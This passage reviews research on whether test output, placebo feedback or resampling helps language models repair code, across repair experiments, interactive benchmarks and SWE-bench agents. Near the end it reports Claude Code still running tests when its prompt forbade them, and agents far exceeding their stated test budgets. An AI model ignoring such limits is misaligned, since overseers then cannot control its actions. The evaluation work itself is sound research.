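İşcan studied harder cases with even smaller models, of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment used only model-task pairs for which all eight earlier samples had failed the public tests. The main sample had 290 such pairs, covering 202 tasks from MBPP+ and HumanEval+ (HumanEval with extra tests). Under each condition, the model wrote four new programs per pair. A pair counted as solved only if one of them also passed private tests.

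The feedback listed up to six failed public tests. The placebo described earlier had generic bullet points instead.

| What the prompt added to the task | Pairs solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling) | 26 |
| Failure notice only | 23 |
| Failed program and notice | 8 |
| Failed program, notice and generic bullet points (placebo) | 11 |
| Failed program, notice and failed tests | 26 |
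| Failed tests only | 15 |

With the failed tests in the prompt, the models solved 15 more pairs than with the placebo. To judge whether this could be luck, İşcan looked at the pairs on which the two conditions gave different results. The models solved 22 of these only with the real tests and 7 only with the placebo. If the content made no difference, each of the 29 would be equally likely to fall on either side, and the probability of at least 22 favouring the real tests would be

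Σ C(29, k) / 2²⁹ for k from 22 to 29, or about 0.004.

The content of the feedback mattered in this sample, but it only offset the harm from including the failed program in the prompt, so the full repair prompt just matched resampling. The two methods solved mostly different pairs, with only six in common.

Adding the failure notice alone lowered the count by just three pairs, so the notice was not the cause of the harm. The count fell from 23 to 8 when the prompt also included the program. İşcan notes that including the program also made the prompt much longer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the program's content from that of its length.

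Anchoring alone does not easily explain the bottom row. Showing the models failed tests without any program led to 11 fewer solved pairs than resampling, even though there was no old code to copy. This may be chance, or almost any extra material may distract models this small.

### Does the content of the feedback matter?

Verma found no detectable benefit from the content of test output, while İşcan found a significant one. Much of the disagreement disappears when both results are put on the same scale. Verma reports differences over all 378 tasks, including the many that never needed a retry. Among only the tasks that failed at first, test output beat the placebo by 0 to 7 percentage points. İşcan's 15 extra pairs amount to a gain of 5 points (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 9).

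Test output did at least as well as the placebo in all six of Verma's configurations. Each comparison included only 110 to 302 failed tasks, so a real effect of 3 or 4 points would often not be statistically significant.

The choice of tasks probably matters too. Resampling solved 42% of the tasks that Verma's 1.5B model had failed at first, but only 9% of İşcan's pairs, which were still unsolved after eight samples. When resampling alone solves many of the tasks, fewer are left where information about the error could help.

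İşcan's further runs make the positive result look less secure. On 60 pairs from outside the main sample, the placebo did better than the real tests by two pairs. On another 69, the real tests did better by one. Counts this small vary a lot by chance. In the main run, the number of pairs that resampling solved for the first time rose from 4 in the first round to 11 in the fourth, even though every round used the same prompt.

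Test output probably gives models of this size a small benefit, too small for either experiment to measure well. The two researchers agree on the larger effect: these models are less likely to succeed when the prompt includes a failed program without feedback than when they are simply asked again.

In the set of 69 pairs, every failed program had passed at least a third of the public tests. Showing the model that program with real test facts solved six more pairs than resampling, and showing it with the placebo solved five more. A partly correct program seems to have helped a little, whichever text came with it. By contrast, among the 159 pairs in the main sample whose best earlier program had passed no public test, repair with real test facts solved eight fewer than resampling. İşcan did not preregister either comparison, and the gain over resampling on the 69 pairs could be chance (p =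 0.07). Still, both results fit Verma's idea that the harm from anchoring depends on how bad the old program is.

Both papers are single-author preprints that cover only short Python functions. They provide little evidence about agents working in large codebases with far stronger models.

### Better and worse feedback

When real test output helps a model no more than a placebo does, the model may be ignoring the output, or the output may contain little that the model can use. Varying the quality of the feedback helps distinguish these cases.

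*FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the same faulty programs with six kinds of feedback. The 572 tasks were short functions from HumanEval, project code from the CoderEval benchmark, and 178 real bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of issues from public Python projects. Outside SWE-bench, the faults came from automatic changes to correct code or from another model's wrong answers, so the models were mostly repairing code they had not written. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed after one repair.

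| Feedback | Average of five models | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the code is wrong | 53.1 | 60.2 |
| Warnings from a static analyser | 49.2 | 56.0 |
| Test results | 57.9 | 66.9 |
| Advice from a model that had not seen the solution | 48.8 | 57.3 |
| Advice from a model that had seen the solution | 62.9 | 68.7 |
| Notice, warnings, test results and informed advice together | 63.6 | 71.4 |

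Compared with the bare notice, which serves as a placebo, test results raised scores by 4.8 points on average and helped all five models. The gain was largest for DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in the group, at 6.7 points.

On the SWE-bench bugs, the difference was larger after three rounds. DeepSeek-R1 had fixed 75.7% with test results and 65.7% with the notice, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had fixed 68.6% with test results and 57.6% with the notice. Dai and colleagues ran the three-round experiment only once per setting, so the exact figures are uncertain. The same tests supplied the feedback and judged the repairs, so some of the gain from test results could come from code that fits the quoted cases but isn't correct in general.

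Two kinds of feedback led to worse results than the empty notice: the output of the static analyser, which inspects code without running it and flags problems such as style violations and unused variables, and advice from GPT-4o-mini when it had not seen the correct solution. The content of these messages must have affected the models, because messages they ignored would have done no harm.

In one of the paper's examples, the bug was an extra argument in a function call. The test report included a traceback to that call, and the model removed the argument. The uninformed advice suggested changes in several places, and the model added exception handling but did not fix the faulty call.

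Dai and colleagues' results show that the five models act on what the feedback contains, whether this helps or hurts their performance. The experiments did not include resampling, so they can't show whether any of the models would have done better by writing the function again from scratch.

In *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics*, Wu, Yu and Yin (2026) looked much more closely at just two historical bugs. One was in the Python library humanize, in a function that formats file sizes. The other was in how pathspec, a library that matches file names against patterns, handles trailing spaces. A model first revised its own solution for ten rounds without seeing the hidden tests, until it settled on a program that ran but was wrong. It then kept revising under different kinds of feedback. Wu and colleagues repeated this from five separate runs per bug and measured the share of hidden tests that passed.

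| Feedback after ten rounds of self-revision | humanize bug | pathspec bug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 40% |
| Generic | 14% | 40% |
| Mismatched | 14% | 40% |
| Error report | 47% | 52% |
| Root cause of the error | not tested | 100% |

Generic feedback changed the humanize code substantially but did not improve it. This suggests that changing the program is not enough, and that the model also needs some guidance toward a better one. Mismatched feedback did no better. Like the unrelated test output that Gehring and colleagues used, it resembles real feedback but does not describe the actual fault.

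For the pathspec bug, the error report led to complete repairs in some cases and worse programs in others, and the average gain could be chance. An explanation of the root cause led to a complete repair in all five runs. Olausson and colleagues likewise found that models repaired more programs when people explained the bug.

Wu and colleagues screened candidate bugs partly by whether targeted feedback produced an informative contrast, so they describe their results as case studies. The results show that the content of feedback can determine whether a repair succeeds, but not how often this happens.

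### Feedback that is almost ideal

The opposite approach is to make the feedback as good as possible and see how much of it a model uses. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with maths, science and general-knowledge questions rather than code. Whenever a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake, using the correct answer and, where one existed, a full worked solution. A filter removed the final answer from the explanation. The model then tried again, up to ten times, with all its earlier answers and the feedback on them in the prompt.

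The content of the feedback made a large difference here too. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, scored 73.3% on AIME, a maths competition, when the feedback included explanations, and 26.7 points lower when it was told only that its answers were wrong. The explanations added 10.6 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Even so, every model fell short of the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. After ten rounds, even the best models were 15–25% below that accuracy on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet in extended thinking mode, where it reasons at length before answering.

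Jiang and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to classify the errors that the two Claude versions still made at the end. It attributed between 63% and 100% of them, depending on the dataset, to "feedback resistance", and most of the rest to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. The term "feedback resistance" covers any failure to incorporate clear and accurate feedback, even when the model accepts the explanation and then makes another arithmetic mistake.

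Some of the failures look like anchoring. On multiple-choice questions, the models often returned to the same one or two wrong options round after round, even though they could have reached the right answer just by ruling out each option they had already tried.

Jiang and colleagues tried to stop two Llama 4 models from repeating their earlier answers. Raising the temperature a little each round made the answers more varied but hardly more accurate. It helped more to generate 25 answers at a time, discard those the model had already given, and pick one of the rest at random. Accuracy still fell short of the target, so repetition was only part of the problem.

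The researchers could not find the rest of the cause. A model's confidence in its first answer did not predict whether it would correct itself, and neither did the popularity of the subject or the number of reasoning steps a question needed. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so a shared set of impossible questions does not explain the result.

Smaller models can also benefit from good feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares responses revised with and without the user's comment on what was wrong. On naturally occurring data, the comment raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. Verma's small models may have gained so little from test output partly because they had to work out the problem from it, whereas a user's comment states the problem directly.

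### From small models to frontier models

The evidence on anchoring comes mainly from models that are very small by current standards. Extrapolating from short exercises, Verma expects the penalty to disappear not far above 7 billion parameters, because stronger models write better first attempts. But if the harm depends on the quality of the failed program, anchoring could also hurt a frontier model on tasks hard enough that its first attempt is poor.

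There is also evidence that stronger models respond to the content of feedback. Dai and colleagues found that test results helped every model they tried, including a reasoning model from May 2025, and Jiang and colleagues found a larger effect of content. But the models in both experiments were more than a year old by October 2026, and neither experiment included resampling. Verma and İşcan compared resampling, a placebo and real test output, but only for models of up to 7 billion parameters. These experiments therefore do not show whether, for stronger models, the benefit of test output outweighs the harm of keeping the old program in the prompt.

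## Interactive coding benchmarks

In an interactive benchmark, the agent can run commands, read the output and decide what to run next, whereas in the repair experiments described so far, the researchers decide what the model sees after a failure. Interactive benchmarks have also tested much stronger models than the placebo studies did. But most of them compare many turns with a single turn, so their main reported gains combine the effects of feedback and extra attempts.

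### What a curve of success against turns can show

A single-program benchmark runs one program against its tests and records whether it passes. A multi-turn benchmark also needs rules for how many turns the agent gets, how many answers it may submit, and whether the agent or the environment decides when to stop. These rules can greatly affect the score.

The usual summary plots the share of tasks solved within k turns against k. The curve shows how many turns are worth allowing and where progress stops. It can also show that one model solves more tasks on the first turn while another improves more over later turns.

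The curve's shape, however, is little evidence of whether feedback helps. Resampling, in which no attempt uses information from earlier ones, also produces a curve that rises steeply and then flattens, as in the first section's example of 100 tasks. To find out what feedback adds, a study has to plot the resampling curve for the same tasks and measure the gap between the two curves.

In *QuantCode-Bench* (2026), where models write programs that carry out trading strategies, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 75.8% of tasks on the first turn, 95.2% by the third and 97.5% by the fifth, with no further gain by the tenth. The benchmark's table doesn't show how many tasks the model would solve by resampling, that is, by making independent attempts without feedback. If every task had the same chance of success, three independent attempts would solve 1 − 0.242³, or 98.6%, of tasks. If the model always solved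 some tasks and never solved the others, three attempts would still solve 75.8%. Resampling would score somewhere between these extremes, so compared with resampling, the effect of feedback by the third turn could be anywhere from a gain of about 19 points to a loss of about 3.

### InterCode

*InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) converted existing datasets into 200 interactive tasks in Bash (a command language for Linux), 1,034 in SQL (a language for querying databases) and 117 in Python. The main experiments used Bash and SQL. In an SQL task, the agent receives a question about a database and writes a query. The environment runs it and returns the matching records or an error message. The agent has ten turns. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

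| Model | SQL, one turn | SQL, ten turns | Bash, one turn | Bash, ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.1 | 73.7 | 34.0 | 48.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.5 | 47.3 | 34.5 | 46.5 |
| text-bison (Google) | 11.5 | 12.9 | 17.0 | 22.5 |

These scores are outdated, but the reason GPT-4 did much better on SQL with more turns still matters. The prompt did not name the database's tables or columns, so an agent with one turn had to guess them, while an agent with ten turns could look them up.

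One of the paper's examples shows how. The question asks for the name of the TV channel that carries a series with an episode called "A Love of a Lifetime". An agent based on GPT-3.5, with a prompt that asked it to write down its reasoning before each command (a method called ReAct), solved the task in seven turns:

| Turn | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `SHOW TABLES` | Three tables: `cartoon`, `tv_channel`, `tv_series` |
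| 2 | `DESC tv_series` | The table's columns, including `Episode` and `Channel` |
| 3 | `SELECT Channel FROM tv_series WHERE Episode = 'A Love of a Lifetime'` | 700 |
| 4 | `SELECT series_name FROM tv_channel WHERE channel_number = 700` | Error: no column `channel_number` |
| 5 | `DESC tv_channel` | The table's columns, including `id` and `series_name` |
| 6 | `SELECT series_name FROM tv_channel WHERE id = '700'` | Sky Radio |
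| 7 | `submit` | Correct |

The commands in turns 1, 2 and 5 could not have answered the question. The agent used them to find out what to ask, which is exploration as defined earlier. The description in turn 5 was more informative than the error in turn 4, because it listed every column name while the error ruled out only one. The next query worked.

With a plainer prompt, the same model failed the same task. It first queried two invented tables, `table1` and `table2`. After the error, it listed the real tables and read the descriptions of both relevant ones. It then wrote a query that linked them correctly but included a `Channel` column that `tv_channel` does not have. Deleting that column would have given the right answer. The agent had already collected all the information it needed to make this fix, but it tried other faulty queries until it ran out of turns.

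To measure how much of the gain came from discovering table and column names, Yang and colleagues put the database schema, which lists them, in the prompt. GPT-3.5 then solved 67.9% of tasks in one turn and 72.8% in ten. This gain of 4.9 points compares with 36.8 points without the schema. They did not run this test on GPT-4.

The same experiment shows how well each model explored. Without the schema, GPT-3.5's score rose from 10.5% with one turn to 47.3% with ten, closing about 64% of the gap to its one-turn score with the schema. Google's text-bison could write the queries, since it solved 61.4% of tasks in one turn when it had the schema. But without the schema, ten turns raised its score by only 1.4 points, about 3% of the gap, so it made almost no use of the same chance to look up the names.

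When GPT-3.5 was not given the schema, its gain could hardly have come from fresh draws alone, because it would have had to guess the names. This is good evidence that it used what it found. The 4.9-point gain with the schema is harder to interpret. The environment ended the run as soon as a query earned full marks, so the agent had up to ten scored guesses, while the baseline had one. The prompt also told the agent to expect a score between 0 and 1 with each result, and because the scoring gave partial credit for matching records, the agent was getting hints about the hidden answer.

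Asking GPT-3.5 to reason first raised its SQL score from 47.3% to 58.7% and cut its share of invalid commands from 46% to 7%, but lowered its Bash score from 46.5% to 20.5%. The Bash comparison is not entirely fair, because the reasoning agent had to decide when it was finished, whereas the plain loop stopped at the first correct answer.

All the curves flattened before the tenth turn. Curves for fresh draws flatten too, as shown above, but the logs show that some of these agents were stuck. In late turns, agents often repeated earlier commands or made small changes to a query that needed a different approach.

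### MINT

In InterCode's plain loop, every command also counts as an answer. *MINT* (Wang, Wang et al., 2023) separates running code from answering. On each turn, the model either runs Python code and receives the output or proposes a solution. It may propose only two solutions, and if the first is wrong, the only feedback is that it was wrong. *MINT* tests limits of one to five turns. Its 586 tasks include maths and knowledge questions, short Python functions and the ALFWorld household tasks described earlier.

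Because solutions are capped at two, turns beyond the second give a model no extra guesses at the answer. GPT-3.5 still rose from 16.9% with two turns to 36.2% with five, and Claude Instant from 32.2% to 45.9%. These gains must come from access to code execution or simply from more room to work. The cap is a weaker control on programming tasks, because a model can test several programs on the public tests before it submits one.

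Claude 2 solved 26.4% of tasks in one turn and Claude Instant solved 12.1%, but Claude Instant did better with five turns, solving 45.9% to Claude 2's 39.9%. Ranking the models by their single-turn scores would have put them in the wrong order for interactive work.

Xingyao Wang and colleagues summarised each curve by the slope of a straight line fitted to its five points. GPT-3.5 had the steepest slope, at 8.2 points per turn, partly because the researchers had used it to screen the tasks. They dropped the tasks it finished within two turns, so its scores at one and two turns were bound to be low.

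They also tested natural-language feedback, with GPT-4 playing a helpful user. Its comments raised GPT-3.5's five-turn score from 36.2% to 51.4%. When GPT-4 commented on its own work, its score fell from 69.5% to 68.8%, which fits Huang and colleagues' finding that models gain little from reviewing their own answers.

The paper's most surprising result was about instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests rather than only continue text. Some developers tune on example answers, and others use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer.

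| Model | Version | One turn | Five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Base | 1.9 | 26.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | RLHF | 4.3 | 17.9 |
| Code Llama 34B | Base | 0.2 | 28.2 |
| Code Llama 34B | Tuned on examples | 2.6 | 17.1 |
| Lemur 70B | Base | 1.0 | 26.3 |
| Lemur 70B | Tuned on examples | 3.8 | 37.0 |

All three tuned models did better with one turn, but two did much worse with five. The results by task type suggest a narrower explanation than a loss of the ability to use feedback.

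For Llama 2, nearly all of the loss came from the household tasks, where the score fell from 59.0% to 21.6%. The tuned version did slightly better on reasoning and slightly worse on code. For Code Llama, about a third of the loss came from programming, where the tuned model did not follow the required format and wrapped all its code in a tag used in its training. The benchmark could not run that code, so the low score does not show how the model would have responded to execution results. Xingyao Wang and colleagues decline to conclude that RLHF harms multi-turn performance in general. They suggest that Lemur improved because its tuning data included multi-turn conversations.

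### ConvCodeWorld

*ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gave 21 models up to ten rounds of feedback on 1,140 Python problems. Every condition included compiler messages. The nine conditions combined these with results from no tests, some tests or all tests, and with no comment, a novice's comment or an expert's comment. GPT-4o wrote both kinds of comment. Its novice comments mostly put the other feedback into words, while its expert comments were based on comparing the program with the correct solution. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by the end.

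| Feedback | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | Code Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first program only) | 46.0 | 50.8 | 41.6 | 21.8 |
| Compiler only | 46.0 | 50.8 | 41.6 | 21.8 |
| Compiler and some tests | 60.3 | 60.5 | 45.5 | 22.9 |
| Compiler and all tests | 70.5 | 67.6 | 46.1 | 23.0 |
| Compiler, all tests and novice comment | 72.5 | 69.6 | 56.6 | 30.5 |
| Compiler and expert comment | 89.7 | 82.3 | 85.4 | 61.7 |
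| Compiler, all tests and expert comment | 92.5 | 86.2 | 85.6 | 55.2 |

Compiler messages alone left all four scores unchanged. Code Llama's first programs all compiled, for example, so it received no error messages. Extra turns do not appear to help a model that has no sign its program is wrong. This condition is not a resampling baseline, though, because it does not prompt the model to write a different program.

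Test results raised GPT-4's score by up to 24.5 points and Code Llama's by 1.2. A stronger model may also gain more from just being told to try again, so the experiment does not show how much of GPT-4's gain came from the details of the failures. Code Llama's small gain is consistent with Verma's finding that test output added little for small models.

The novice comments suggest why, since they added 2 points for GPT-4 but 10.5 for DeepSeek-Coder, even though GPT-4o wrote them without seeing the solution. DeepSeek-Coder could evidently fix more programs when a stronger model interpreted the test results for it. Olausson and colleagues saw the same pattern when they gave weaker models explanations from GPT-4.

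Expert comments had by far the largest effect, and they nearly eliminated the differences between some models. A 6.7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder solved 35.2% of problems unaided and 82.8% with expert comments, slightly ahead of GPT-4o. But the commentator had seen the answer, and although Han and colleagues checked that the comments did not leak the solution's code, an accurate description of the necessary change can be nearly as useful. *Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback* (2026) warns that when feedback reveals more of the repair, the score partly measures the feedback instead of the model.

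More feedback did not always help. Qwen1.5-32B solved 75.9% of problems with expert comments alone but 57.1% when it also received the full test results. Training on one mix of feedback did not carry over well to other feedback. ReflectionCoder-33B, a version of DeepSeek-Coder trained on test results with simple comments, scored slightly higher than the original with that mix but 4 points lower with expert comments alone.

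Han and colleagues also measured how quickly models solved problems, giving a score of 1/k to a problem solved by the kth program and 0 to one never solved. With the fullest feedback, GPT-4o had a higher average score than GPT-4 (65.3 against 64.8). GPT-4o solved more problems at first, but GPT-4 gained more from later turns and solved more in the end (92.5% against 86.2%).

### debug-gym

*debug-gym* (2025) gives agents pdb, Python's debugger, which can pause a program at a chosen line (a breakpoint) and print its variables. In the first section's example, an agent could pause `second_largest` before it returns and see the duplicate 5 in the sorted list `[3, 5, 5]`.

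This makes debugging a test of exploration, because the agent has to decide where to pause and what to inspect. In Zheng and colleagues' study, by contrast, the scaffold supplied the intermediate values.

The paper tested three simple agents on three benchmarks. It concludes that the strongest models could make some use of the debugger but were "still far from being proficient debuggers", and that cheaper models did worse. It attributes these weaknesses to a shortage of training data that records sequences of debugging decisions by people or programs. That explanation is plausible, but the experiments with ready-made models could not test it. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the conclusion may no longer hold.

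### Newer benchmarks and current models

In some 2026 benchmarks, "multi-turn" means instead that the requirements arrive over several turns. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user reveals them gradually, and the best models score between 25% and 27%, compared with about 50% when they are given the full request. In *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), each round adds new requirements to the same project, and the run ends at the first failure. These benchmarks test whether an agent can keep up with a changing task, so a low score does not mean that it makes poor use of test results.

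*Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) reports the effect of extra rounds. Six models wrote web pages to match a design and received sparse yes-or-no feedback on the result. Going from one round to 20 raised Grok 4.1 Fast's score from 53.2 to 57.1 and Kimi K2's from 48.9 to 49.0. These gains are small for 20 rounds, and some of them could have come from repeated attempts rather than the feedback.

*FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the comparison that the older benchmarks lack. An agent has to make working code run faster without changing its behaviour. An attempt succeeds if the new code passes all the hidden checks and the speedup exceeds random variation in timing. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, had three rounds on 25 tasks. After the first round, it received either no timing information, the measured speedup, or timing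 feedback that accounted for random variation. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

| Feedback | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (blind retry) | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Measured speedup | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Timing with allowance for noise | 4 | 7 | 7 |

With timing feedback, the count rose from 4 tasks to 10 (16% to 40%), but blind retries alone raised it from 4 to 8, so at most two of the six extra tasks can be credited to the feedback. Shijian Wang and colleagues emphasise the larger rise and say that timing feedback directly resolves the agents' difficulty with measuring speed. Their reported p-value of 0.031 compares the third round with the first. On the same test, the two-task difference between feedback and blind retry could not give a p-value below 0.5. Agents given the more detailed timing feedback ended one task below blind retry.

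Repeated attempts still help current models. Six systems solved 26% to 40% of the full set of 60 tasks in an average attempt. Their scores rose by 10 to 21 percentage points when a task counted as solved if any of three independent attempts succeeded.

In the control condition, Astra's agents could still run and time their own code within a round, so the experiment measured how much the benchmark's timings added to the agents' own. The agents' own timings can be badly misleading. On one task, Astra timed its new code on data it had made up and found it about 100 times faster. On the benchmark's workloads, the code was only 1.15 times faster, a gain too small to distinguish from noise.

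## Repository agents with test execution allowed and forbidden

If agents make good use of test results, they should solve fewer tasks when they cannot run tests. Lin and colleagues checked this on real bugs with two commercial coding agents and one open-source agent. Without execution, the commercial agents' success rate was 1.25 percentage points lower on average, and the open-source agent's average was unchanged.

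### SWE-bench and its faults

The bugs came from SWE-bench, which Dai and colleagues also used. The agent gets the text of an issue from an open-source Python project and the project's code from before the fix. After the agent changes the code, the benchmark runs two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The other set passes on the old code and checks that the change has not broken anything else.

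Unlike the models in most of the repair experiments, a SWE-bench agent has to find or write a relevant test itself, so the feedback it gets depends on what it chooses to run.

Lin and colleagues used two subsets of the benchmark, Lite (300 tasks) and Verified (500 tasks). Software engineers had screened the Verified tasks for clear descriptions and fair tests, but many faults remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole subset. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives an earlier estimate of the error rate as 5–10%.

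The most common fault was a test that required details missing from the issue. One issue is a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the issue, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Other tests check for extra functionality, as in a task from the maths library SymPy where the tests cover three issues but the description covers only one.

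OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested had seen some of the tasks or their solutions in training. Given a short hint about a Django bug, GPT-5.2 named the class and method to change and the exact condition to add. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified in February 2026 and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken too.

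Both faults can hide any benefit of running code. A model that has memorized a fix has less need to run anything, and a task whose tests reject correct fixes will usually be scored as a failure whether or not the agent can run code.

### Five levels of access

Lin and colleagues examined 7,745 public traces from four agents and twelve models and found an average of 8.8 test runs per task. The average ranged from 2.0 for GPT-5.2 in mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold, to 18.7 for Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands, a larger one.

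Tests that agents ran late in a conversation passed more often than early ones. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet in OpenHands, the pass rate rose from 42% in the first third of the conversation to 72% in the last. Lin and colleagues suggest that agents refine their understanding as they work. But a test that reproduces a bug should fail before the fix and pass after it, so the pass rate would rise even if the agent had worked out the fix by reading the code.

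For the experiment, they took the first 100 tasks from each subset and ran three agents on them: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much weaker open model. Each agent attempted each task once at five levels of access, which made 3,000 runs:

- **Prohibited:** the prompt told the agent not to run the project's tests or scripts, and the packages they needed were not installed.
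- **Budget of one or three:** the prompt set a budget of one or three points. A test run cost one point and a script 0.3.
- **Cost-aware:** the agent could run anything, but the prompt asked it to keep the cost in mind.
- **Unrestricted:** the prompt set no limit.

Agents could read and search files at every level, and even those forbidden to run tests had a basic Python interpreter for simple commands. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

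| Agent and subset | Prohibited | Budget of one | Budget of three | Cost-aware | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

The outcome differed between the prohibited and unrestricted conditions for only 53 of the 600 agent-task pairs. The agent succeeded only with execution in 29 of these and only without it in 24. If execution made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than half the time.

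The middle columns are harder to interpret because nothing enforced the budgets. With a budget of one test run, Claude Code attempted about six per task, and OpenCode attempted about 13 per task on Lite, more than it attempted with no limit. Lin and colleagues' own counts therefore contradict their description of OpenCode's best results, in the second column, as coming from "a single well-chosen execution". OpenCode submitted a patch (a set of code changes) for 74 Lite tasks in this condition and 50 in the unrestricted one, but that can't be because it ran fewer tests.

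When the prompt prohibited running tests, Codex complied almost perfectly, but Claude Code still attempted nearly 0.8 test runs per task. About half of these attempts produced a usable pass or fail. They were concentrated in a few tasks, and Claude Code made none on 82 of the Lite tasks and 84 of the Verified ones.

Lin and colleagues therefore reran Claude Code on the Verified tasks with its settings changed to block commands that run tests. It solved 63 tasks, compared with 67 when unrestricted. This gap of four points is slightly wider than the original three, but the leaks don't explain why the agent did so well when forbidden to run tests.

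Forbidding test execution made Claude Code much cheaper and faster to run. It used 56% fewer tokens on Lite and 62% fewer on Verified, and finished in about half the time. Codex used 13.5% fewer tokens on Lite and 0.9% fewer on Verified, and its running time changed little. Users who never run a project's code also don't need to install and maintain a working environment for it.

### Why running tests changed so little

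An agent might run code before its first edit to find the fault, or afterwards to check its patch. Lin and colleagues looked at both uses.

Execution did little to help the commercial agents find the right file. On tasks they solved in both conditions, they edited at least one file from the developers' own fix over 95% of the time, with or without execution. That rate is bound to be high, because a patch usually has to change the right file to pass the hidden tests. Failed attempts are more informative, and in about 85–91% of them the agents still edited a correct file. Execution changed this rate by less than two percentage points. Most of these failures came from making the wrong change to a correct file.

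Many patches were also never revised after testing. With unrestricted execution, Claude Code made only one edit in 54% of its runs and Codex in 60.5%. Claude Code changed code after a test run in 67.5% of cases and Codex in 31.0%, but Claude Code's figure includes first edits that followed a test of the original code. In at least 21.5% of its runs, the only edit came after such a test. At most 46% of its runs had a second edit, so Claude Code revised a patch after testing it in fewer than half of them.

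When the agents did test their patches, the results were only weakly related to whether the patches were right. For Claude Code, 48.6% of test runs after the first edit passed on tasks it solved in both conditions, compared with 40.7% on tasks it failed in both. Codex's tests passed slightly more often on tasks it failed in both conditions (55.6%) than on tasks it solved in both (51.7%). Environment problems, such as missing packages, accounted for another 15–34% of these runs.

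Claude Code failed some tasks in both conditions. In 81% of those where it tested its patch, at least one of its own tests passed. For Codex, the figure was 100%. These percentages are approximate because Lin and colleagues count 84 of these persistent failures for Claude Code in one table and 58 in another.

A patch can pass the agent's tests and fail the official ones for several reasons. An agent that has misread the issue may write a test based on the same misreading. If the agent in the first section's example takes "second-largest distinct value" to mean "second item in the sorted list", it may write a test that expects 5 for `[5, 5, 3]`, and the faulty program will pass. In *Reflexion*, too, many wrong programs passed tests the model had written. A test may also check too little. Lin and colleagues count a script as a success if it finishes without an error, even if it never compares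 the output with the right answer.

Sometimes, though, the agent's test is right and the official one is at fault. In the `get_annotation` task, an agent could write a correct fix and a sound test for it and still fail the official test. OpenAI's audit suggests that such cases are common among the tasks strong models keep failing, so the gap between an agent's tests and the official ones is partly due to faults in the official tests.

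OpenCode, by contrast, got a passing test in only 11% of the persistent failures where it tested its patch, so it usually had evidence that something was wrong. It revised its code more often than the commercial agents but rarely found a fix. Its failures were closer to those in the repair experiments with small models, where the models received feedback but could not use it.

### What the small gap can and cannot show

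Lin and colleagues also ran an equivalence test to see whether the data rule out a gap of five points or more in either direction. With only 100 tasks per comparison, just one of the six comparisons, Codex on Verified, passed.

Pooling the results for the two commercial agents gives a tighter estimate. Execution helped in 21 of the 400 pairs and hurt in 16. If the pairs are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the benefit is about −1.7 to +4.2 points. This makes a large average benefit unlikely on these tasks, but it does not rule out one of three or four points. A benefit of that size would still matter, because the best score on Verified rose by only six points in the six months before February 2026, according to OpenAI.

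The experiment also limited how much execution could help. The commercial agents solved about 64% of the tasks in both conditions, and on those tasks execution could at most confirm a patch that the agent would have found anyway. When Claude Code could run code, it solved 15 of the 73 tasks that it had failed without execution, but it failed 11 that it had solved without execution, for a net gain of four. A second attempt without execution would also have solved some of those 73 tasks.

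Lin and colleagues conclude that execution helps mainly on particular tasks. They would have needed several runs per task in each condition to show this, because a single pair of runs cannot distinguish a task where execution helps from one where the agent was lucky. On the 13 Verified tasks whose official fix changed four or more separate places in the code, Claude Code solved six without execution and three with it. They say this refutes the idea that execution helps more on complex bugs, but a difference of three tasks, again from single runs, is far too small to do so.

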